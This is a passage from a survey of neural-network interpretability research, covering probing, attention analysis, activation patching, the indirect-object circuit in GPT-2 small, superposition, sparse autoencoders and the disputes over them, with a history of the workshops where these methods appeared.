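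The result also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Earlier researchers had needed a non-linear probe to read the board from the activations of a network trained on the game Othello. At BlackboxNLP 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that a linear probe could read the board if it predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. Linear probes can still miss information. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each item by the size of the activations instead of their direction.

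### Control tasks

A probe can score highly because of what it learns in its own training, rather than what the network has learned. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that probes could identify parts of speech quite accurately from a recurrent network with random weights. The network's activations still reflected which words were nearby, and a probe that recognises "cabinet" can memorise that it is a noun.

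John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Cabinet" might always count as a verb and "loan" always as an adverb. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only succeed by memorising words. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

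They tested probes for parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equal in the first column, but the control task shows that the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control task also affects comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second but less selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

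In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes. They argued that researchers who want to measure how much information activations contain should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one will underestimate it. They also pointed out that activations computed from a sentence cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. This implies that probes are useful for measuring how easily the information can be extracted rather than how much there is, and limiting the probe's complexity makes sense for that purpose.

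### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Control tasks measure how selective a probe is, but even a highly selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use, such as the negation in the loan applicant's sentence.

In a 2024 paper, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained 25 versions of a document-retrieval model and measured how easily a probe could extract gender and occupation from its representations. Ease of extraction usually had little to do with how well the model performed. The models' results showed gender bias, but the representations did not cause it.

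A probe can detect information in a model's activations, but to show that the model uses it, a researcher has to remove or change it and watch the output. Curt Tigges and colleagues did this with sentiment in a paper at the same workshop. They found a single direction in the activations that separated positive text from negative. Removing it at every word lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the model had evidently gathered some of the sentiment at punctuation marks, which have none of their own.

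### What attention maps show

Transformers also offered something to read without training a classifier. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every word a set of weights over the words in the text. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output for a word is

output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

where αᵢ is the weight on word i and vᵢ is a list of numbers that the head computes from that word.

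At the first BlackboxNLP workshop, David Mareček and Rudolf Rosa built syntax trees from a translation system's attention weights. The trees were often correct for noun phrases and short verb phrases, but not for larger units.

The following year, Kevin Clark and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads of a standard BERT model in *What Does BERT Look At?*. For each word, they took the other word to which a head gave the most weight and checked whether the two had a particular grammatical relation. They compared each head with a simple rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

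| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Article or similar word to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some attention heads had each specialised in one grammatical relation without being trained to, but no head covered grammar as a whole. Choosing the best of 144 heads makes a good score more likely by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 40 percentage points.

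Clark and colleagues also found that over half of the attention in BERT's middle layers went to a marker that separates parts of the input. Their gradient analysis suggested that changing these large weights would hardly affect the model's output. They proposed that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply, as when a head for direct objects processes a word that isn't one.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

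Many researchers had treated attention weights as explanations of individual predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this assumption on recurrent networks with an attention layer. The weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. For many predictions, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave nearly the same output.

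The formula for a head's output shows how that can happen. Suppose the values for "never" and "missed" are both 1. The output is then 1 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The bank's analyst would conclude from the first map that the model relied on "never", and from the second that it relied on "missed". The values can easily be similar in a recurrent network, because the running summary at "missed" already reflects "never".

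Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so swapping them afterwards for one prediction proves little. They managed to train whole networks that gave the same predictions with different attention weights, but the original weights worked better when used to guide a simpler model. On some of the data sets, equal weights for every word worked almost as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little there. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not refute the first.

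The two sides were partly using different standards. Jain and Wallace's results are a serious problem for anyone who, like the rejected loan applicant, wants *the* reason for a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results show that attention weights still contain information about how a network solves its task, which is closer to what Clark and colleagues wanted from the weights.

At BlackboxNLP 2020, Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova observed that most people who present attention as an explanation want to know which input words mattered most. For that purpose they recommended saliency methods, which follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one step of it. This is the stronger argument for choosing a method, but the retraining tests on photographs are a reason not to trust a saliency score just because it covers the whole computation.

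Researchers continued to use attention after the dispute. In 2024, Sean Xie and colleagues trained a model's attention weights directly to make them better explanations. Seyedali Mohammadi and colleagues compared attention with experts' explanations of posts about mental health and found little agreement in any model. Their result doesn't show whether attention reflects a model's reasons, because an explanation can match a person's reasoning without being what caused the model's decision, as Alishahi and colleagues warned in their 2019 report on the first workshop.

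### Growth at the main conferences

BlackboxNLP stayed about the same size, with 56 papers and abstracts in 2018, 46 in 2023 and 53 in 2024. But the interpretability and analysis track that the main conferences ACL and EMNLP set up in 2020 grew 78% by 2023, from 90 papers to 160. Mosbach and colleagues report that this was the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020.

The track covers more than model internals. Mosbach and colleagues include any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work, so they count studies of a model's mistakes as well as probing studies. The increase is also a poor measure of interpretability's share of the two conferences. Still, 70 additional papers a year is more than the whole BlackboxNLP programme of 2024.

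### What ICML and NeurIPS gained from language research

WHI and BlackboxNLP together accepted 73 papers and abstracts in 2018. At least eight (11%) used probes, and all eight were at BlackboxNLP. A researcher who tracked only the ICML workshops would find no clear case of probing that year and would later record probes on language models as new. Most of that apparent change was an established method arriving at a different conference. The same is true of attention analysis, and of studying the inside of language models more broadly.

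Neither circuits nor sparse autoencoders appear in the 2018 titles, although one paper made sentence representations sparser to make them easier to interpret. Giulianelli and colleagues edited activations for a purpose similar to that of activation patching, but they used a probe to choose the change instead of copying activations from another run. BlackboxNLP's organisers listed mechanistic interpretability among their topics in 2023, the year before the ICML workshop. Of the 35 papers in the 2024 proceedings, at least four use probes, three use activation patching or approximate its effect, and two are about sparse autoencoders. These newer methods therefore reached language workshops at about the same time as ICML, and language researchers' earlier work cannot explain their rise.

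The programmes show which methods came first, but not whether later researchers learned them from earlier ones. Mosbach and colleagues' citation data offer some evidence of contact, since papers on machine learning and large language models cite interpretability research from ACL and EMNLP more often than papers on most other subjects do. Some mechanistic researchers may still have come up with probing independently, because training a small classifier on activations is a fairly obvious thing to try.

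## Activation patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to choose how to change a network's activations. Activation patching needs no probe, because the new activations come from running the same model on a different sentence. Researchers use it to find circuits and to check whether a feature from a sparse autoencoder has the effect expected from its label.

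### A patching experiment, step by step

Consider the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The obvious next word is "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the obvious next word is "John". To find out which parts of a model carry this information, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations. This is the clean run.
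2. Run it on the altered sentence. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the altered sentence again, but overwrite one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.
4. Calculate how much of the original output comes back.

The last step uses a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures the output in the same way, in this example as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". (The score, or logit, is the number a model gives a word before it turns all the scores into probabilities.) The table gives invented results for three attention heads, assuming the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run.

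| Head patched | Difference in scores | Recovery by score | Recovery by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 75% | 85% |
| B | −2 | 17% | 8% |
| C | −3.6 | −10% | −2% |

For head A, the recovery is (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 0.75. The last column converts the same results into the probability of "Mary" when only the two names are possible. Patching in head C's clean activations makes the model favour "John" even more, so this head works against the right answer. The effect is barely visible in the probabilities because the model already gave "John" a probability of about 95% before patching.

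In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda found that such choices can lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. They recommend the difference in scores, partly because probabilities can hide components like head C. They also prefer swapping words to adding random noise to the input, a common method that can put a network into a state no real text would produce.

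Even with a well-chosen pair of sentences, activation patching can miss components that do the same thing in both. For example, a component may detect that the next word should be a name, but that is true of both sentences, so its activations hardly differ and its recovery score is close to zero.

Patching is also slow, because every component needs its own run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that he worked on at Anthropic, which estimates the effect from gradients:

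estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each component. Like gradient saliency maps, these estimates are unreliable where the output has levelled off.

### Where patching came from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took its method from the statistics of medical trials. It begins with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, which some of them treat with aspirin. The aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so part of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin. This part is called an indirect effect. The paper gives a neuron or an attention head the same role in a language model that aspirin has in this example.

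They studied gender bias in GPT-2. In their example, the model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure one neuron's part in this, they left "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it has when the sentence contains "man":

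indirect effect = ratio after the swap / original ratio − 1

If the swap doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1. This method is activation patching with the result reported on a different scale.

To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and swapped the attention weights from the last word. In GPT-2 small, swapping 10 heads had as large an effect as swapping all 144. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so matching the total doesn't mean the 10 were the only heads that contributed to it.

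Vig and colleagues also tested a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, a control like the one that several saliency methods failed. Its total effect on the sentences about professions was 0.12, compared with 112.28 for the trained model, and its indirect effects were not concentrated in a few heads. This test was easier to pass than the one for saliency maps because an untrained model has almost no bias to trace.

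Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test a theory of how a model reasons about negation. They presented the paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, at BlackboxNLP that November. Dancing implies moving, but "not moving" implies "not dancing", so "not" reverses the inference. A simple algorithm for such problems works out how the two words are related and reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not".

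BERT did not follow this algorithm at first. After standard training, it judged 94.4% of the sentence pairs without "not" correctly, but only 2.2% of the pairs with "not". Extra training on negated sentences raised its accuracy on the pairs with "not" to 90.0%, even on words that had not appeared under negation in that training. Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the retrained model stored the relation between the two words and used it to reach its answer.

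Probes detected the relation at 34 of the 36 places they looked at in the network. For the interchange test, they copied the activations at a given place from one example into another. If that place stores the relation, the answer should flip when the two examples have different relations and stay the same otherwise. They tried every pair of their 2,678 examples at the most promising place, about seven million runs. BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts within four groups of examples, the largest with 98.

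Groups of that size would almost never arise by chance, but 98 examples are less than 4% of the data. Although the probes suggested that the information was nearly everywhere in BERT, the intervention confirmed its use for only a few small groups of examples. Geiger and colleagues ran the full test at only one location, so BERT may use other locations for other sentences.

### From image circuits to transformers

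Patching ranks components by their effect, while a circuit also describes how they work together. Researchers first looked for circuits in image classifiers. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections of a network trained on photographs. One neuron detected cars, and its strongest inputs came from neurons that detected windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights were higher for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The researchers could read how the neuron detected cars more or less directly from these weights.

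Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, compare later circuit research to work in the 1990s that had already extracted simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks.

A transformer is harder to read from its weights because its attention changes with every text. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made progress by studying transformers with no more than two layers and no feed-forward layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total for each word, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting it, so they could separate the contributions of different attention heads. Within each head, one set of weights determines which earlier words the head attends to, and a separate set determines what it copies from them.

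The best-known circuit from this work completes repeated phrases using two attention heads, neither of which could do this alone. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A head in an early layer has marked "Sally" with the information that "Aunt" came before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the word with that mark and copies it, so the model predicts "Sally".

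### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Kevin Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a real language model, GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model had to complete the sentence about Mary and John by naming the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. They generated over 100,000 sentences of this kind from templates. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

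To find out how, they worked backwards from the output, patching particular connections between heads instead of whole heads. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark each word with the word before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
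| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the right name's score when the name movers are missing |

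In this explanation, the model finds the repeated name, rules it out and copies the other one. To test *faithfulness*, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences about other people. The remaining heads produced a difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. To test *completeness*, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when they chose the heads at random, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently. The circuit was therefore still missing some of the mechanism. They also tested *minimality* by checking that each head in the circuit mattered.

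The 87% is an average over one kind of sentence, and it depends on how the researchers disabled the other heads. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues found that small changes in this procedure could greatly alter faithfulness scores. The number is good evidence that the 26 heads are central to the task, but it does not mean that Wang and colleagues explained 87% of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects.

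The most surprising finding was that backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, so the difference in scores fell by only about 5%. A researcher who measured importance by removing heads would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. *Copy Suppression* (2023) warns that negative heads cause a related problem, because methods that look only for helpful components leave them out and give an unfaithful account of the model.

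*All's Fair in Love and Love* also gives one of the negative name movers a more general role. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing examined the head on ordinary text instead of sentences about drinks. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head lowers that word's score. Their summary says that this rule explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour. The head is therefore a general check against repetition, though it had looked like an odd part of a circuit for names. Wang and colleagues' description was accurate for their task but too narrow, and the same could be true of any circuit studied on only one task.

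### Superposition

It is also hard to describe what many heads and neurons contribute to an answer, because they do several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

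A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in its activations instead of its own neuron. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. The overlap does little harm if the features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks trained on features that are rarely active learn to store them this way.

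*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states a stronger form of the underlying assumption: at a given place in the model, every activation is approximately a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative strength. The problem is then to recover both the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in neuroscience and signal processing had studied this problem, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, since the 1990s.

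### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns the features from a very large number of saved activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations a into a longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from f:

encoder: f = ReLU(Wₑa + b)

decoder: â = W_d f

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either active or off. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second favours using few features at low strengths. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the second penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

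Suppose the bank's language model has a layer with two activations, x and y, and the autoencoder has learned three features. (All the numbers and labels are invented.)

| Feature | Direction | Encoder formula | Strength for (1.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debt | (1, 0) | x − y | 0 |
| Negation | (0, 1) | y − 2x | 0 |
| Prompt payment | (0.6, 0.8) | x + y − 1 | 1.8 |

For the activations (1.2, 1.6), the first two formulas give negative numbers, which become 0, leaving one active feature with a value of 1.8. The decoder multiplies 1.8 by (0.6, 0.8) to get (1.08, 1.44), so the squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 and the loss is 0.22. The autoencoder could also have rebuilt the activations perfectly with 1.2 of "unpaid debt" and 1.6 of "negation", but the penalty would then be 0.28, giving a higher loss than the single feature does.

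The example also shows a typical fault. A strength of 2 would rebuild the activations exactly, but the loss is lowest at 1.95 because the penalty slightly reduces the strength of every feature. Later designs, such as gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, try to correct this.

The other fault is more serious. Suppose the applicant's sentence, "I have never missed a payment", activates both "unpaid debt" and "negation" with a strength of 1. For these activations, (1, 1), the encoder outputs 0 for "unpaid debt", 0 for "negation" and 1 for "prompt payment". The analyst would see a label that fits the sentence but miss that the model represents it as a combination of debt and negation. The analyst therefore also has to change the feature's strength and check whether the model's output changes as expected from the label.

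### The two studies of 2023

Two groups applied this method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on a single-layer transformer. They extracted over 4,000 features from its 512 neurons. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features far easier to interpret.

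Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked independently and with slightly larger models. They used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, according to a forum post about the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. They scored how interpretable the features were with an automatic procedure from OpenAI instead of human raters. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A second step uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and more accurate predictions give a higher score. The autoencoders' features scored higher than neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods.

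The same group also returned to the indirect-object task. By patching individual features between two runs, they located the cause of the model's answer more precisely than with other ways of dividing up the activations. This result is more convincing because a feature can have a good description without affecting anything. Both studies used small models, but Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

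### First appearances at workshops

These techniques reached workshops at different times. Patching appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2020, more than three years before the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The earliest clear cases of work on circuits in language models and on sparse autoencoders are from Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB), a NeurIPS workshop held on 15 December 2023.

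The name is easy to overlook, since it contains neither "interpretability" nor "mechanistic". In describing the 2024 edition, NeurIPS emphasises how design choices, such as the mix of training data, lead to a model's behaviour. But the 2023 programme had room for research on internals as well:

- Cunningham and colleagues presented their sparse autoencoders as a poster.
- Callum McDougall and his co-authors were on the programme, with the head that suppresses repeated words as their subject.
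- Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy used attribution patching to find circuits automatically, and on average recovered known circuits better than the existing automatic methods.
- Zhang and Nanda presented their comparison of ways to patch.
- Rhys Gould, one of the speakers in NeurIPS's *Contributed papers (4 presentations)*, worked on *Successor Heads*, about attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and do the same for numbers and months.

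This work's share of the workshop can't be determined. The programme for the NeurIPS workshop *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)* lists 30 papers by author, without titles, and omits Zhang and Nanda's, so there were at least 31. The dates are also only upper limits, because a search of every 2021 and 2022 workshop could find an earlier paper.

| Technique | Earliest clear workshop paper | Date |
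|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Geiger and colleagues, BlackboxNLP | November 2020 |
| Circuits in language models | Syed and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues, ATTRIB | December 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues, ATTRIB | December 2023 |

Some of these papers appeared again later. The paper on suppressing repeated words is in BlackboxNLP's 2024 proceedings. The study of sentiment by Curt Tigges and co-authors was at the same workshop and had also been on the ATTRIB programme. Some of the work that looks new in BlackboxNLP's 2024 programme was therefore a year old. The autoencoder paper went on to ICLR, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

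### Tests of circuits and features

By July 2024, researchers were questioning their own methods. The organisers of the ICML mechanistic interpretability workshop asked in their call for papers whether circuits and features were the right way to think about models. They also asked for fair comparisons in which mechanistic methods beat simpler ones, such as linear probes. Three of the five papers that won prizes or honourable mentions examined the methods themselves.

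One paper, by Aaron Mueller, explained why backup heads are a problem for any method that defines a cause as something whose removal would change the result. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing one doesn't change it, so an experiment that removes components one at a time misses both.

Claudia Shi and colleagues won third prize for *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which turned the informal idea of a circuit into statistical tests of three criteria. A circuit should behave like the full model, the model should lose the behaviour without the circuit, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. To test the last criterion, they compared the effect of removing a connection from the circuit with that of removing one known to be unnecessary.

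Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had built into a model passed, which suggests that the tests work. Circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. A trained model may not keep each behaviour in a small, separate part, in which case a better search would not find a circuit that passes every test.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to test because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. In these games, the state of the board provides a list of facts that a good set of features should include, such as "there is a knight on F3". The team measured how well the best single feature detected each fact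 and how much of the whole board they could rebuild from the features.

The autoencoders recovered a good part of the board but did less well than linear probes trained to find the same facts. The comparison favours the probes, because they learn from the right answers, but it still shows that the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to separate out. Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a training method that gradually changes the penalty so that it depends less on how strong the features are and more on how many are active. This improved the results and addresses the autoencoders' tendency to understate how strong features are.

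A year later, Mueller and many co-authors published *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* at ICML's main conference. It compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part scores how well a method finds the circuit for a task. Attribution patching and related methods did well, as did methods that learn which connections to switch off. The other part scores how well a method finds where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of a name. The best method learns a direction from labelled examples and tests it with interchange interventions. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

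BlackboxNLP based its 2025 competition on this benchmark. In the comparison, newer circuit methods improved on older ones. The result for autoencoders was worse than the board-game result, because this time the features failed to beat the units they were supposed to replace.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind also reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, particularly kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team published the results in a post titled *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, and moved most of its effort to other work.

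Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran a wider comparison on 113 data sets. They chose conditions where a ready-made set of meaningful features should help, such as few training examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoders sometimes did better than standard methods on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

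Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that the AxBench researchers had picked the wrong features. A feature can be active whenever a text mentions a concept but have little influence on what the model writes next. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov discarded the features with little effect on the output. Steering with the rest worked two to three times better, and nearly as well as methods that learn from labelled examples. Another reply to AxBench, mentioned in Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone*, claims in its title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

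Kenny Peng and colleagues accepted the negative results but limited their conclusion to tasks that start with a known concept. Nearly all of the tests use an autoencoder to find or act on such a concept, for example a harmful request. Anyone who knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe instead. The case for an autoencoder is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, such as when an analyst wants a list of everything that might have influenced the bank's model. This defence is reasonable and fits the evidence, but features found this way are harder to check because there is no right answer to compare them with.

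Another criticism concerns the interpretability scores. In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The automatic procedure rated many of the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Because a random network has learned nothing, these features probably reflect patterns in the text. Even random weights give the same word similar activations each time, and a feature that is active on the word *payment* is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found signs that the features of trained models were more abstract, but the usual scores did not capture the difference.

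Researchers made the same objection to saliency maps in 2018. It counts against any paper whose only evidence is that the features are easy to describe, but it does not refute findings that researchers confirmed by changing a feature and observing the output, as Cunningham and colleagues did on the indirect-object task.

Features also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting point. About 30% of the features were shared across runs. An autoencoder's description of a model can therefore be useful without being the only one, much as different attention weights can lead to the same prediction.

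Researchers had not settled the matter by 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether trained autoencoders beat random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests both sides rely on. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several known faults in autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and *absorption*, in which a general feature such as "debt" fails to respond to "mortgage" because a more specific feature responds instead. Work on the method still continues, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) studies how features affect the rest of the model, an area where the evidence from 2025 was weakest.

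## What the 2024–2025 programmes contain

Sparse autoencoders accounted for a modest share of interpretability workshop papers by 2025, despite the prominent dispute over them. At ICML's 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, eight of the 82 papers name the method in their titles. The clearest change since 2016–2018 is in the models that researchers study.

### Which programmes can show a change

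A workshop with a call for mechanistic papers will mostly receive them, so its programme can't show whether authors' preferences have changed. The programme of a workshop with a broad call is better evidence, because authors could have submitted work on almost any method.

| Workshop | Call | Papers accepted | Papers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, ICML 2024 | Model internals | 93 | 5 prize winners |
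| Foundation-model interventions, NeurIPS 2024 | Changing how large models behave | 33 posters | 33, by title |
| Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision, CVPR 2025 | Internals of image models | 11 in the proceedings | 11, by title |
| Mechanistic interpretability, NeurIPS 2025 | Model internals | Unknown | None |
| Interpretable AI, NeurIPS 2024 | Broad | At least 31 | None |
| Actionable Interpretability, ICML 2025 | Practical uses of any method | 82 | 82, by title |
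| BlackboxNLP 2025 | Broad, but only for language | 28 full papers, 26 abstracts | 54, by abstract |

The Interpretable AI workshop at NeurIPS 2024 would be the best match for the early workshops. Yadav (2024), in *[CFP] NeurIPS'24 Workshop* invited papers on both classical methods and language models' internals. Rich Caruana spoke at the workshop, as he had at those in 2016, and his subject was still readable models for tabular data. Later that day, Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, assessed the evidence for sparse autoencoders. But NeurIPS's *Interpretable AI* lists 30 papers by author, without titles, which is not enough to classify the programme. The list also seems incomplete, because *IAI Workshop @ NeurIPS 2024 paper accepted* (2024) announces another paper, on explaining an image classifier's answer by showing similar examples.

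Attendance figures are scarce. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the NeurIPS 2025 mechanistic workshop attracted over 600 people. About as many had signed up for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018. The 2024 Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) accepted 25 of 37 submissions, and just over 100 people registered for its in-person day.

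### The workshops on model internals

The mechanistic workshop at ICML 2024 was the largest of the programmes whose size is known. ICML gave first prize to a paper on how language models represent categories and hierarchies of concepts. The other four winners were the papers on reading activations, testing circuits, defining causes and scoring sparse autoencoders. Judges picked these five papers for their quality, so the winners are a poor guide to the methods in the other 88 papers.

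Even less is known about the NeurIPS 2025 programme. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025) is a blog post by a researcher who presented three papers there. The first argues that adversarial attacks, which fool a model with small changes to its input, exploit the overlap between features in superposition. This would help explain why an attack designed for one model often works on another. The second shows how correlations in the training data affect the arrangement of overlapping features, which can form ordered circles. The third is a benchmark for methods that write fluent text to activate a chosen feature.

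NeurIPS lists the titles of all 33 posters from the workshop on interventions on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Fourteen of the titles name a language model, six mention steering, and three mention sparse autoencoders.

Some papers at the vision workshop applied new methods to old kinds of model. Of the 11 papers that CVPR lists, three study convolutional networks, the kind of image classifier on which researchers tested saliency maps in 2018. One uses a sparse autoencoder to study InceptionV1, and another examines ResNet18, a smaller version of the network in the retraining test. None of the 11 titles mentions saliency maps. The other eight papers cover transformers that process images, image generators, and models that combine pictures with text.

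Of the 44 titles at the last two workshops, five (11%) are about sparse autoencoders. The actionable workshop had a narrower call for papers, but its share was not noticeably higher, at 10%. The two mechanistic workshops may have had more.

### The actionable workshop

The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability had 33 posters in its first session, 29 in its second and 20 online, after removing the duplicate. Six titles contain "sparse autoencoder", and two use variants such as "sparse autoencoding". Six of these eight papers use sparse autoencoders to change what a model does, for example to make it less toxic or to remove a concept from an image generator. Another examines a model that interprets medical scans, and one is mainly about training better autoencoders.

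Steering appears in 11 titles, three of which are also about sparse autoencoders. The workshop's subject probably raised that number, since steering is an obvious way to act on a finding about a model's internals. The timing of the mechanistic workshop may also have affected the programme. It met at ICML in 2024 and at NeurIPS in December 2025, so mechanistic researchers had no workshop of their own at ICML in July 2025, and some evidently came to this one instead. Neel Nanda, who helped organise both mechanistic workshops, co-wrote three of the papers, and Mueller and colleagues presented their benchmark for circuits.

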